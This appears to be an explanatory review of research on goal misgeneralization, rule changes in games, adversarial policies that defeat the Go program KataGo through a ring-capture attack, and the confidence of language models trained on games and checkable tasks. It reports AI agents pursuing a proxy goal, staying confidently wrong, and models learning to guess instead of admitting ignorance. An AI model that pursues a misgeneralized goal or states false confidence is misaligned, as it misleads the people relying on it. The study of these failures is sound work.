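In these experiments, agents scored lower on new levels mostly because they played them badly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can also play well but go to the wrong place. They trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels, far more than needed to close the usual gap between scores on training levels and new ones. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, they moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still jumped the pits and dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored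 the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but behaves as if it were pursuing a goal other than the one the reward was for. The reward was written correctly, but "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same points in every training level, so the reward favored neither, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

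Langosco and colleagues give a test for whether an agent's behavior is better explained by a goal or by a fixed rule for reacting to what lies directly ahead. They compare how probable the agent's path would be under each explanation. In a simulated grid world, a path leading efficiently to the goal's old location was millions of times more probable if the agent was pursuing a goal. A path that wandered until it reached a memorized route was more probable under the fixed rule, so it counts as a failure of skill. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so the evidence for CoinRun is the agent's observed behavior.

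That evidence needs a baseline, because an agent that runs to the right will often bump into the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The difference could easily come from the trained agent being better at staying alive rather than from seeking the coin.

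When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably in the test, and raising that percentage helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with the coin scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere.

In a similar experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner of mazes. They then placed the cheese within a larger and larger region around that corner, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

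*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible. If the two goals conflict in a share α of the training levels, a policy that pursues the wrong one loses at most α on average, so training can stop at that policy whenever α ≤ ε. In CoinRun with 2% random coins, an agent that ignores the coin still gets it about half the time on those levels, so it loses only about 1% of the available reward. The CoinRun agents learned the difference anyway. The theorem shows only that training can produce a policy with the wrong goal, but in grid-world mazes Abdel Sadek and colleagues did find agents heading for the corner when cheese elsewhere was rare. Training methods that seek out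 the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues changed the ratio of keys to chests rather than the location of an object. They trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to pick up the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

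### Did the agent expect a reward?

The moved coin also gives some evidence about confidence. PPO, the algorithm used here, trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy, which chooses the agent's actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and PPO uses these estimates to train the actor but not to choose actions.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic therefore predicted a reward at the wall even when there was none. The agent was overconfident as well as unsuccessful, as expected from policy confounding.

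They then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it in 114 episodes and ran straight through every time, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall and fell afterwards. The actor does not use the critic's estimate during play, so the fall is not good evidence that the agent noticed a problem and carried on regardless. It does show that one part of an agent can predict a worse outcome without any effect on what the agent does.

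More recent work suggests that behavior outside the training levels is fairly orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession. They then tested every agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects. Nothing in training determined which object an agent should prefer, so its choices could have been erratic. Instead, Brown and Young could give each object a score for each agent and model the chance of choosing A over B as

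1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the other pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, even when acting on them no longer brought any reward.

The preferences are harder to predict. Shape mattered more than color for most of Brown and Young's agents. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a maze agent trained on a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature matters more probably depends on the objects and the details of training.

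### Exploring where the estimates disagree

If agents fail on new levels because they never learned about situations off their usual path, it might help to make them explore more during training. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried this first on a five-by-five grid. The agent always started in one corner during training and in a different corner during the test, with the goal in the same place. One version explored by making occasional random moves. The other added a bonus to the estimated value of each action,

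c × √(log t ÷ N)

where t is the number of steps so far, N is how often the agent has tried that action in that square, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Both versions soon learned the best route from the training corner. Only the version with the bonus reliably found the best route from the new one, because it had already visited the squares in between.

Counting visits doesn't work in a video game, where the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. EDE, a method for larger games, uses several estimators that share most of one network. Each predicts a range of possible scores for an action. The spread within these predictions measures chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between estimators measures ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty.

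Suppose two estimators each predict 0 or 10 points with equal probability. Their predictions are identical, so the variance of 25 is all aleatoric. If one instead predicts 10 with certainty and the other predicts 0 with certainty, the total variance is still 25, but it is all epistemic. More experience would reduce the uncertainty only in the second case, so EDE gives a bonus only for disagreement between estimators.

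On Procgen, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on. Its average score was about the same as that of the best method of another type. On *Crafter*, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for the same base agent with ordinary exploration. Agents that explored wherever their total uncertainty was high did significantly worse on new levels than agents that explored only where their epistemic uncertainty was high.

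So an agent can form a useful estimate of its own ignorance inside a closed game. During training, EDE uses this estimate to seek out unfamiliar situations, which is nearly the opposite of caution but sensible when a failure only restarts the level. In the test, EDE no longer uses the estimate to choose actions. Its released code usually takes the action with the highest expected score and occasionally a random one, whether or not the estimators disagree.

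### What a gap measures

An accurately measured generalization gap can still mislead. Jiang and colleagues point out in a footnote that an agent that plays at random has no gap, since it does equally badly everywhere. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that researchers should always report the score of random play on the same levels, which takes only minutes to measure.

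The other thing to report is how the agent picks its actions. A Procgen policy assigns a probability to each of 15 actions. The tester can draw an action according to these probabilities or always take the most probable one. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of each of eight games and tested the same agents both ways. These are some of the average scores on new levels:

| Game | Random play | Actions drawn from the policy | Most probable action only |
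|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, where the player digs for diamonds under falling boulders, the same network scores either five times as much as random play or half as much, depending on the rule for choosing its actions. Always taking the most probable action lowers the score in Miner but raises it in FruitBot, so there is no simple correction.

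Keshari suggests that the scores were very low because an agent without randomness can repeat a failing sequence forever, while random play eventually reaches the goal by chance. This would be the same failure as in the clothing game, where the agent said "shirt" twenty times. Keshari's experiments did not isolate the cause, but Mohanty and colleagues report a similar problem from one team in the 2020 competition. The team's agent got stuck in one place when it always took the most probable action, and died early when it drew actions at random. Reducing the randomness without removing it improved the scores in every game.

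The gap between scores on training levels and new levels can be misleading without the score for random play. In Heist, where the player has to steal a gem from behind a series of locks, agents scored 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on new ones after longer training, a gap of 3.94. These two scores alone understate the loss of skill. Random play scores 3.15 on the same new levels, so there is no sign that any skill carried over. Agents coped better with new levels in FruitBot, where they kept about four fifths of their lead over random play, even though the gap after the same training was larger, at 5.92 points.

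The gap can also shrink because the agent plays worse. After the shorter training, switching to the most probable action cut the Heist gap from 1.54 to 0.71, but it lowered both scores to below random play.

Keshari's results also make it harder to treat the spread of a policy's probabilities as a measure of doubt, because some of that spread is between actions that do the same thing. In Miner, for instance, three of the 15 actions move the agent left. The policy's entropy in that game was about 3.0 bits out of a possible 3.9, which would suggest hardly any preference, but it fell to about 1.0 bit after Keshari combined the actions that had identical effects in each state. Across the eight games, duplicate actions accounted for between 32% and 66% of the entropy.

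These findings don't overturn the older results. Keshari examined the code of twelve earlier projects, eleven of which test on new levels. At least for agents of this type, all eleven sample actions from the policy on both training and new levels, so the comparison is fair. In nine of them, the code does not explicitly choose this rule where it runs the test. Keshari does not say that any published number is wrong, and the agents in this reanalysis were fairly weak, with short training and only a few runs per game. But weak training probably doesn't explain the Heist result, because the original Procgen agents also finished close to random play on new levels of the easier version.

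The older scores should be compared with a baseline above zero. Agents trained on 100 CoinRun levels solved 66.6% of new ones, but much of that score may require little understanding of the level. In the later Procgen version of the game, random play solves about a third of the levels, and an agent trained without seeing the screen solves about half. The comparison is rough because the two versions differ somewhat. Justesen and colleagues included random play in their 2018 experiments, so they could tell that their *Zelda* agents sometimes did worse than chance.

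### New levels, old rules

A new CoinRun level may have wider pits or more enemies, but obstacles still kill the agent and it still gets a reward for collecting coins. Moving the coin doesn't change the rules either; it only breaks a regularity the agent relied on. These experiments are good evidence that agents fail on unseen levels of a known game, and that training on more levels from the same generator usually helps. They can't show what an agent does when an enemy turns friendly or a coin becomes poisonous, which would be closer to the unmentioned house rule in Monopoly.

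The experiments also reveal little about whether agents could tell when they were in unfamiliar levels. Apart from the look at the critic, they mainly measure scores and choices, and the games give agents almost no way to express doubt. An agent can't ask for help or decline a level, and standing still earns nothing. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of Procgen levels are solvable, so giving up is almost never the right decision. An agent that recognized every unfamiliar level would have the same actions available as one that recognized none, and might well get the same score.

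## Experiments with changed rules and unfamiliar opponents

In novelty injection experiments, researchers let an agent master a game and then change the game without notifying the agent. For example, a key might stop working after the agent has trained on thousands of mazes where keys always worked. An unfamiliar opponent can cause similar trouble even if it follows all the rules.

### The key that stopped working

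Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) built *NovGrid*, a toolkit for changing small grid worlds in which an agent collects keys, opens doors and tries to reach a goal. The experimenter chooses an episode, and from then on the toolkit loads an altered grid. The agent's task, list of actions and observation format stay the same, although an action may now have a different effect.

The toolkit includes 11 changes. Some alter objects, so that a door needs two keys instead of one, or lava becomes harmless. Others alter actions, so that a single forward command moves the agent two squares, or the agent slows down when it carries something. Balloch and colleagues also sort changes by their effect on the length of the best solution: barriers make it longer, shortcuts make it shorter, and "deltas" do not change its length.

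A score doesn't always show whether an agent has noticed a change, because an agent can miss a new shortcut and still score as well as before. For example, if a previously locked door is now open, an agent that still fetches the key first will reach the goal as quickly as it used to.

When a change to the game hurts an agent's performance, NovGrid measures the drop and the recovery. Resilience is the trained agent's score in the changed game, before any further learning, minus the score of an agent that acts at random. The other measures are the trained agent's score after one episode in the changed game, the score at which it levels off, and the number of steps it takes to reach that score.

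As a demonstration, Balloch and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 500,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with two keys and one door, then switched which key opened the door. Random play earns nothing in this game, and the trained agent's resilience was only 0.05. After one episode of further learning, it scored 0.22. After another 300,000 steps, it leveled off at about 0.8, somewhat below its old score.

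The slow recovery reveals more about the agent than the initial drop does, since no learner could have predicted that the key would stop working. A person whose yellow key no longer fits would try the blue one, but this agent needed more than half as many steps to recover as its entire original training took. Like the agent in the clothing game, it had never needed a way to respond when its first choice failed. This result comes from one agent facing one change, and Balloch and colleagues present it as a baseline for better methods to beat.

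The US defense research agency DARPA partly funded NovGrid and also ran SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a program on sudden changes of this kind. Researchers in this area treat detecting a change and adapting to it as separate abilities, and NovGrid measures only adaptation.

### Noticing a house rule

*Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021), from an earlier project at the same laboratory, describes a Monopoly agent that detects changes by keeping an explicit record of how the game works. The record combines a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts such as "Baltic Avenue costs $80", with if-then rules such as "a roll of five from Baltic Avenue leads to Vermont Avenue". The agent first plays enough ordinary games to fill in the record, then compares every later observation with it and counts any mismatch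 as a novelty. Changes to the dice take longer to detect, because the agent has to watch many rolls before it can be confident that the odds have shifted.

A separate team at the University of Southern California wrote altered versions of Monopoly and told the agent's developers only that any rule or feature of the board might change. The agent detected 73.8% of the changes, each in a single step, and raised no false alarms. The team kept the missed changes secret for use in later tests, but the agent's win rate didn't always fall in games with those changes, so some may not have mattered.

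This result bears on the claim that an agent can't prepare for outcomes nobody listed. The Monopoly agent had no list of possible house rules, but it could recognize many departures from the normal game because it had a thorough record of that game. A guest who knows the printed rules by heart can likewise notice money piling up on Free Parking without having heard of the custom. But Monopoly is a favorable case, because the board is small and the agent receives prices and positions as exact data. In an ordinary kitchen, something slightly new happens every few minutes, so an agent that raised an alarm at every departure from its record would raise alarms almost constantly.

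When the Monopoly agent detects a novelty, it resumes learning and can practice between turns in simulated games that follow its updated rules. It doesn't stop, ask for help or play more safely while it learns.

In another experiment, Peng and colleagues raised the price of some properties to $1,499, just under the $1,500 a Monopoly player usually starts with, or cut some rents to zero. The win rate against a rule-based opponent fell from about 48% to about 25%. After retraining, an agent with a knowledge graph and one without both returned to about 50%, but the agent with the graph got there faster. Because the researchers started the retraining for both agents, the experiment doesn't show how much detecting the change would have helped.

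### Making Atari games easier

A lower score after a change to a game may only mean that the game has become harder. Researchers can rule this out by making the game easier. In *Freeway*, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. If an agent can cross through moving traffic but not between parked cars, it must have learned something narrower than how to cross a road, because added difficulty can't explain the failure.

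*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced 50 variations of 16 Atari games, many of them simpler than the originals. The games' source code isn't public, so the software overwrites parts of a game's memory while the game runs. In *Pong*, the computer-controlled opponent normally moves its paddle up and down with the ball, but in one variation it stands still after returning the ball. The ball behaves as before, so the change should make little difference to a player who watches the ball.

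They trained agents with PPO on the original games and tested them on the variations. They also trained agents directly on the variations and had at least three people play both versions. These are some of the average scores:

| Game and change | Agent, original game | Same agent, changed game | Agent trained on changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
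| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Freeway: all cars move at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Boxing: player has only one working arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The Pong agents had apparently learned to use the opponent's paddle as a guide to where the ball was. The paddle and the ball had always moved together in training, so nothing penalized this, much as nothing penalized running to the right in CoinRun. The problem appeared only when the game was changed. Software that highlights the parts of the screen that influence an agent's choices didn't reveal the problem, because it highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

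The agents trained directly on the changed game provide a useful check on fairness. They scored 18.1 in the altered Pong, so the game is still perfectly learnable. Random play scores −20.1 there, which means that the original agents kept only about a fifth of the lead over random play that direct training gives:

(−12.6 + 20.1) ÷ (18.1 + 20.1) ≈ 0.20

By the same calculation, they kept about 15% in Ms. Pac-Man and 70% in Freeway.

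Kangaroo fails this check. The player is a mother kangaroo who can score by punching monkeys, collecting fruit or climbing up to her joey. When the monkeys and coconuts are removed, people walk to the joey. Even agents trained on this version from the start scored zero, because they never found a reward to learn from. This version is easier for people but apparently harder for this kind of learner, and the zeros are evidence of poor exploration rather than of an inability to cope with change.

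After the change in Pong, the agents lost their huge advantage over people, but they still played about as well as the human volunteers.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They recruited about 130 people online and gave each one 10 to 15 minutes of practice at one of 15 games. Each person then played the original game for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. The agents had trained for 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

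People did better on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in *Bank Heist*, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in the new *Ms. Pac-Man* maze. All six types of agent that learn directly from the screen got much worse in most of the games. The most robust type, IMPALA, still lost more than half of its performance in 10 games.

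Some agents receive a description of the objects on the screen, such as their positions and sizes, instead of raw pixels. Color changes hardly affected them. One type, which chooses actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. But most gameplay changes still caused large drops, so recognizing the objects is not enough if the agent has learned the wrong relationship between them.

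The study's title overstates its evidence. Delfosse and colleagues chose the 15 variations because most agents did worse on them and the researchers expected people not to. The results therefore show that many games have simplifications that hurt agents' performance, but not how often an arbitrary change would hurt it. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the changed version, while the agents' policies stayed fixed. The human players already knew about roads, ladders and falling objects from everyday life.

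Prior knowledge probably explains much of the human advantage in a game like Kangaroo. It is a weaker explanation for Pong, because an agent that had learned to follow the ball could have kept returning it without outside knowledge.

### Certain of winning a lost game

The grid-world and Atari agents had no way to report uncertainty, and the Monopoly agent could only flag a change. The Go program KataGo provides a more direct measure of uncertainty because it estimates its chance of winning from every position. A neural network produces this estimate and a set of candidate moves, and the program uses both to search possible continuations. KataGo learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human professional.

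Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, purely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weaker versions. It could give KataGo's network any position and see the output, but it couldn't inspect the network's weights. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

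The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a different attack. The new adversary forms a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds and captures KataGo's ring of stones. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a measure of how much the program searches before each move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

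The adversary is weak enough at Go that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The attack worked even when the bot had a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost unbeatable.

In games it lost to this opponent, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often just one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate stayed high even many moves after KataGo's position could no longer be saved. At 4,096 visits, KataGo won under 3% of its games against this opponent, about 96 percentage points below its estimate.

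Wang and colleagues tracked these errors with a standard penalty, −ln p, where p is the forecast probability of the actual result. A 50% forecast receives a penalty of 0.69 whether the program wins or loses, while a 99% forecast of a win receives 4.6 if the program loses. In the games KataGo lost, the average penalty was well above normal for most of the game and came close to normal only in the last 40 to 50 moves.

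This is very clear evidence of overconfidence, because KataGo's estimate did not reflect the danger while there was still time to save the stones. More search made its judgments of the decisive positions more accurate, but not accurate enough to stop the attack.

The estimate may still have been reasonable for the games on which KataGo trained. In self-play, the opponent is another copy of KataGo, which might well overlook the same capture and lose. A forecast of 99% could therefore be close to correct between two copies of the program but badly wrong against anyone who knows the trick, even though the rules of Go are the same in both cases.

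### Patching Go programs

In a comment on the post *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, attributes the weakness to a shortage of examples. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, and what the program learns from ordinary fights between groups doesn't transfer well enough to fights that involve a ring. Rings also vary greatly in their size, the gaps inside them and the state of the stones around them, and an adversary needs to find only one kind that KataGo misjudges.

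To counter the attack, KataGo's training began in December 2022 to include a small share of games that start with the attack already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against a version of KataGo that had this training, until it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense over a longer period, along with two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to withstand that adversary, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against all three defended programs, with these results at 65,536 visits:

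| Defense | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because the programs differ in strength and the adversaries had different amounts of training. All three new adversaries used some form of the ring attack. The variations look minor to people, who can defend against all of them about equally easily, but KataGo had to learn each one separately. The transformer result makes it unlikely that the older type of network was the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays an opponent with its own habits is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

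They also found the "gift attack", which exploits Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo gives up two stones to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, though it was less effective when KataGo searched more.

KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when the version of the rule changed. The exact version almost never affects who wins, so the network had learned to ignore it here. Training under a rule apparently doesn't ensure that an agent will account for it in the rare positions where the rule decides the game.

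The defenses did help. Programs learned to beat any fixed adversary with fairly little computing power, and new attacks generally took more computing power to find than the original one. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make the programs robust, especially if researchers find faster ways to produce those attacks.

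KataGo has since moved to transformers. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that the new network plays better and misreads complicated fights less often. These gains are in ordinary play, and given the earlier transformer's losses, there is little reason to expect the new network to stop the ring attack.

### Does ordinary play matter more?

A critic could object that an opponent built to find one flaw tells us little about how a program normally performs, and KataGo's record against people partly supports this. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网 [Guancha], 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. In the deciding game, Shin received a two-stone handicap and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin avoided fights, built up secure territory and won without any exotic attack.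 The result was surprising because KataGo had overwhelmed earlier professionals given the same handicap.

The match also shows how much an estimated chance of winning depends on the assumed opponent. At the start of the deciding game, Shin's estimated chance was 99%, presumably according to a Go program, although professionals with the same two extra stones had usually lost. An estimate based on games between equally strong players understates KataGo's chances against a weaker opponent, and it overstated them against the adversary.

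The ring attack matters little to someone who wants a practice partner, because they mainly need the program to play well in ordinary games. It matters more where people gain from making a program fail, since one person can discover an attack and many others can copy it. People have used the ring attack successfully against several other leading Go programs, including some whose code is not public.

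KataGo's history also casts doubt on the objection's assumption that ordinary use would reveal any flaw worth worrying about. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to practice and analyze their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either of the weaknesses they found before they trained a program to look for them.

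## Confidence of language models trained on games and checkable tasks

KataGo's only indication of doubt is its estimated chance of winning. A language model's response can include a percentage, a refusal to answer or a question. Researchers can compare the same model's responses before and after RL to check whether training in closed environments makes it less cautious without reducing its knowledge, a result the theory allows.

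### From tic-tac-toe to algebra

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature form of poker) and a negotiation over resources. One model played both sides of every game, so its opponent improved as it did. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, without training them on any such questions. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

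Some ways of reasoning seem to have carried over from games to mathematics. Liu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1, to label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the trained model worked through cases one at a time in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, presumably because fewer mathematics problems require it. The model used this calculation in one poker hand when it held the jack, the lowest card, and faced a bet. It calculated that calling would lose 2 chips and folding would lose 1, so it folded.

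Part of the gain may come from the model learning to follow the format or make legal moves, which would help on almost any test. Before training, it won 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while random moves won 24.5%. A player that does worse than random probably has trouble with these basics. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason through problems, gained only 1.4 points from the same games.

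At least one attempt to reproduce the result has also failed. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran the training with the official code and the same small model. Their retrained model scored 45% on AMC-23, a set of competition problems, while the untrained model scored 50%. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The usual version of this test has only 40 questions, so the five-point drop amounts to two answers.

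Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding wins alone can teach the wrong lesson. A model can win a hand by remembering that a king beats a queen or by working out the expected value of each option, and both earn the same point. Only the second is any use in algebra. They had GPT-4 score how abstract the reasoning in each game was (φ, from 0 to 1) and whether it developed from turn to turn (ψ, from −1 to 1). The training signal became

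(result of the game, relative to average) × φ + 0.2 × ψ

so a win through a rule of thumb with φ = 0 earned no credit for winning. Their model scored 60% on AMC-23. On the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, it went from 3.3% to 13.3%, or three more right answers out of 30.

Would more games help? Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had a language model write 26 new two-player games and expanded these and the original three into 336 variants. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in two stages, first on records of a larger model playing the games and then by self-play. These are its average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks, along with two comparisons that used the same amount of training data from the same larger model:

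| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitating the larger model on the three original games | 60.6% |
| Imitating the larger model on reasoning problems that aren't games | 60.8% |
| Imitating the larger model on the enlarged set of games | 62.5% |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a better model, which worked nearly as well with ordinary reasoning problems as with games. The new games and self-play together added about four points.

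Li and colleagues had a second language model, from a different family, program each game again from the same written rules, and they rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different outcomes. This catches programming errors, but it probably also removes games with ambiguous rules. A model trained on the remaining games has little reason to learn to ask what a rule means.

Training on games can also improve models that work with images. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained one on the arcade game *Snake* and on a puzzle about whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Its scores on visual mathematics benchmarks rose more, on average, than those of a model trained on mathematics. But the *Snake* prompts included hints about calculating distances to the nearest apple, so the game training included some mathematics.

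On seven unseen Atari games, the model's total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251. About 70% of that increase came from *Ms. Pac-Man*, where scores are large. The model's score fell from 9 to 0 in *Breakout* and stayed at −26 in *Pong*. When training on *Snake*, the model had to name the worst move as well as the best one, and Xie and colleagues found that this improved its later reasoning. This comes close to teaching caution, but the dangerous move was always one of four listed options.

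*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) uses the most varied training set, with 100 game tasks drawn as grids of text symbols. A small model trained on these tasks solved 63.48% of problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, and beat versions of the same model trained on mathematics or on code.

Language models can learn things from games that help them on other tasks, although the size of the effect is uncertain and those tasks have so far also been closed. Liu and colleagues report accuracy and win rates, which don't show whether a model that has learned when to fold at poker becomes more willing to say "I don't know" in an exam.

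The researchers did find that game training can make a model stop writing out its reasoning. They normally measure each result against the average for that side of the game, because the two sides may have unequal chances. When they left out this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. They attribute this to unstable training, so it isn't clear evidence that reward removes habits a game doesn't need. But a developer who looked only at the games could have missed the decline in general reasoning.

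### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Folding can be the better choice in Kuhn poker because a bad call loses more chips than folding does. Pass-or-fail marking has no such penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 on average, and even one with a 1% chance scores higher on average than "I don't know".

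Training that compares several attempts at the same question encourages guessing if a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Suppose a model attempts a hard question ten times. It guesses five times, getting it right once, and says it doesn't know the other five times. The average score is 0.1, so relative to that average the right guess counts as +0.9 and every other attempt as −0.1. The update therefore discourages saying "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. The five guesses total +0.5 and the five admissions total −0.5, so guessing is favored overall even though most of the guesses were wrong.

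More generally, suppose the model guesses a fraction g of the time and each guess is right with probability p. On average, guessing scores p(1 − g) above the mean and admitting ignorance scores gp below it. As long as the model still does some of each, training pushes it toward guessing whenever p is above zero, though only slowly if p is small. The pressure disappears only on questions where no guess ever succeeds, and designers tend to remove those questions.

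Scoring that rewards only correct answers favors answering over declining, but it doesn't directly affect how sure the model claims to be. If the correct answer is 17, "17, and I'm certain" earns the same point as "17, but I'm guessing". Stated confidence could therefore drift in either direction during training, and developers have to measure it to find out which. They can change these incentives, for instance by penalizing wrong answers, scoring stated confidence or adding problems that have no answer.

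### One model before and after training

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured the confidence of Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They trained the model, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on mathematics problems for about 120 steps using GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same problem. They tested it on five sets of mathematics problems, measuring both the probability it assigned to the text it wrote and the confidence it stated in words.

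| Average over five benchmarks | Text probability, before | Text probability, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence error | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Ranking score (AUROC) | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

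Ma and colleagues' table shows that this kind of training had mixed effects on calibration, although they conclude that the damage was severe. Expected calibration error fell for both text probability and stated confidence, probably because accuracy rose by 11 points, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model's confidence stays the same. Overconfidence error, which counts only the confidence levels at which the model was right less often than its confidence implied, rose for text probability but fell for stated confidence.

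The printed formula makes the overconfidence error one part of the expected calibration error, so it can't be the larger of the two. But after training, the overconfidence error is 0.362 and the expected calibration error is 0.248. The researchers may have averaged only over the overconfident answers. If so, the rise means those answers became more overconfident, but there may have been fewer of them.

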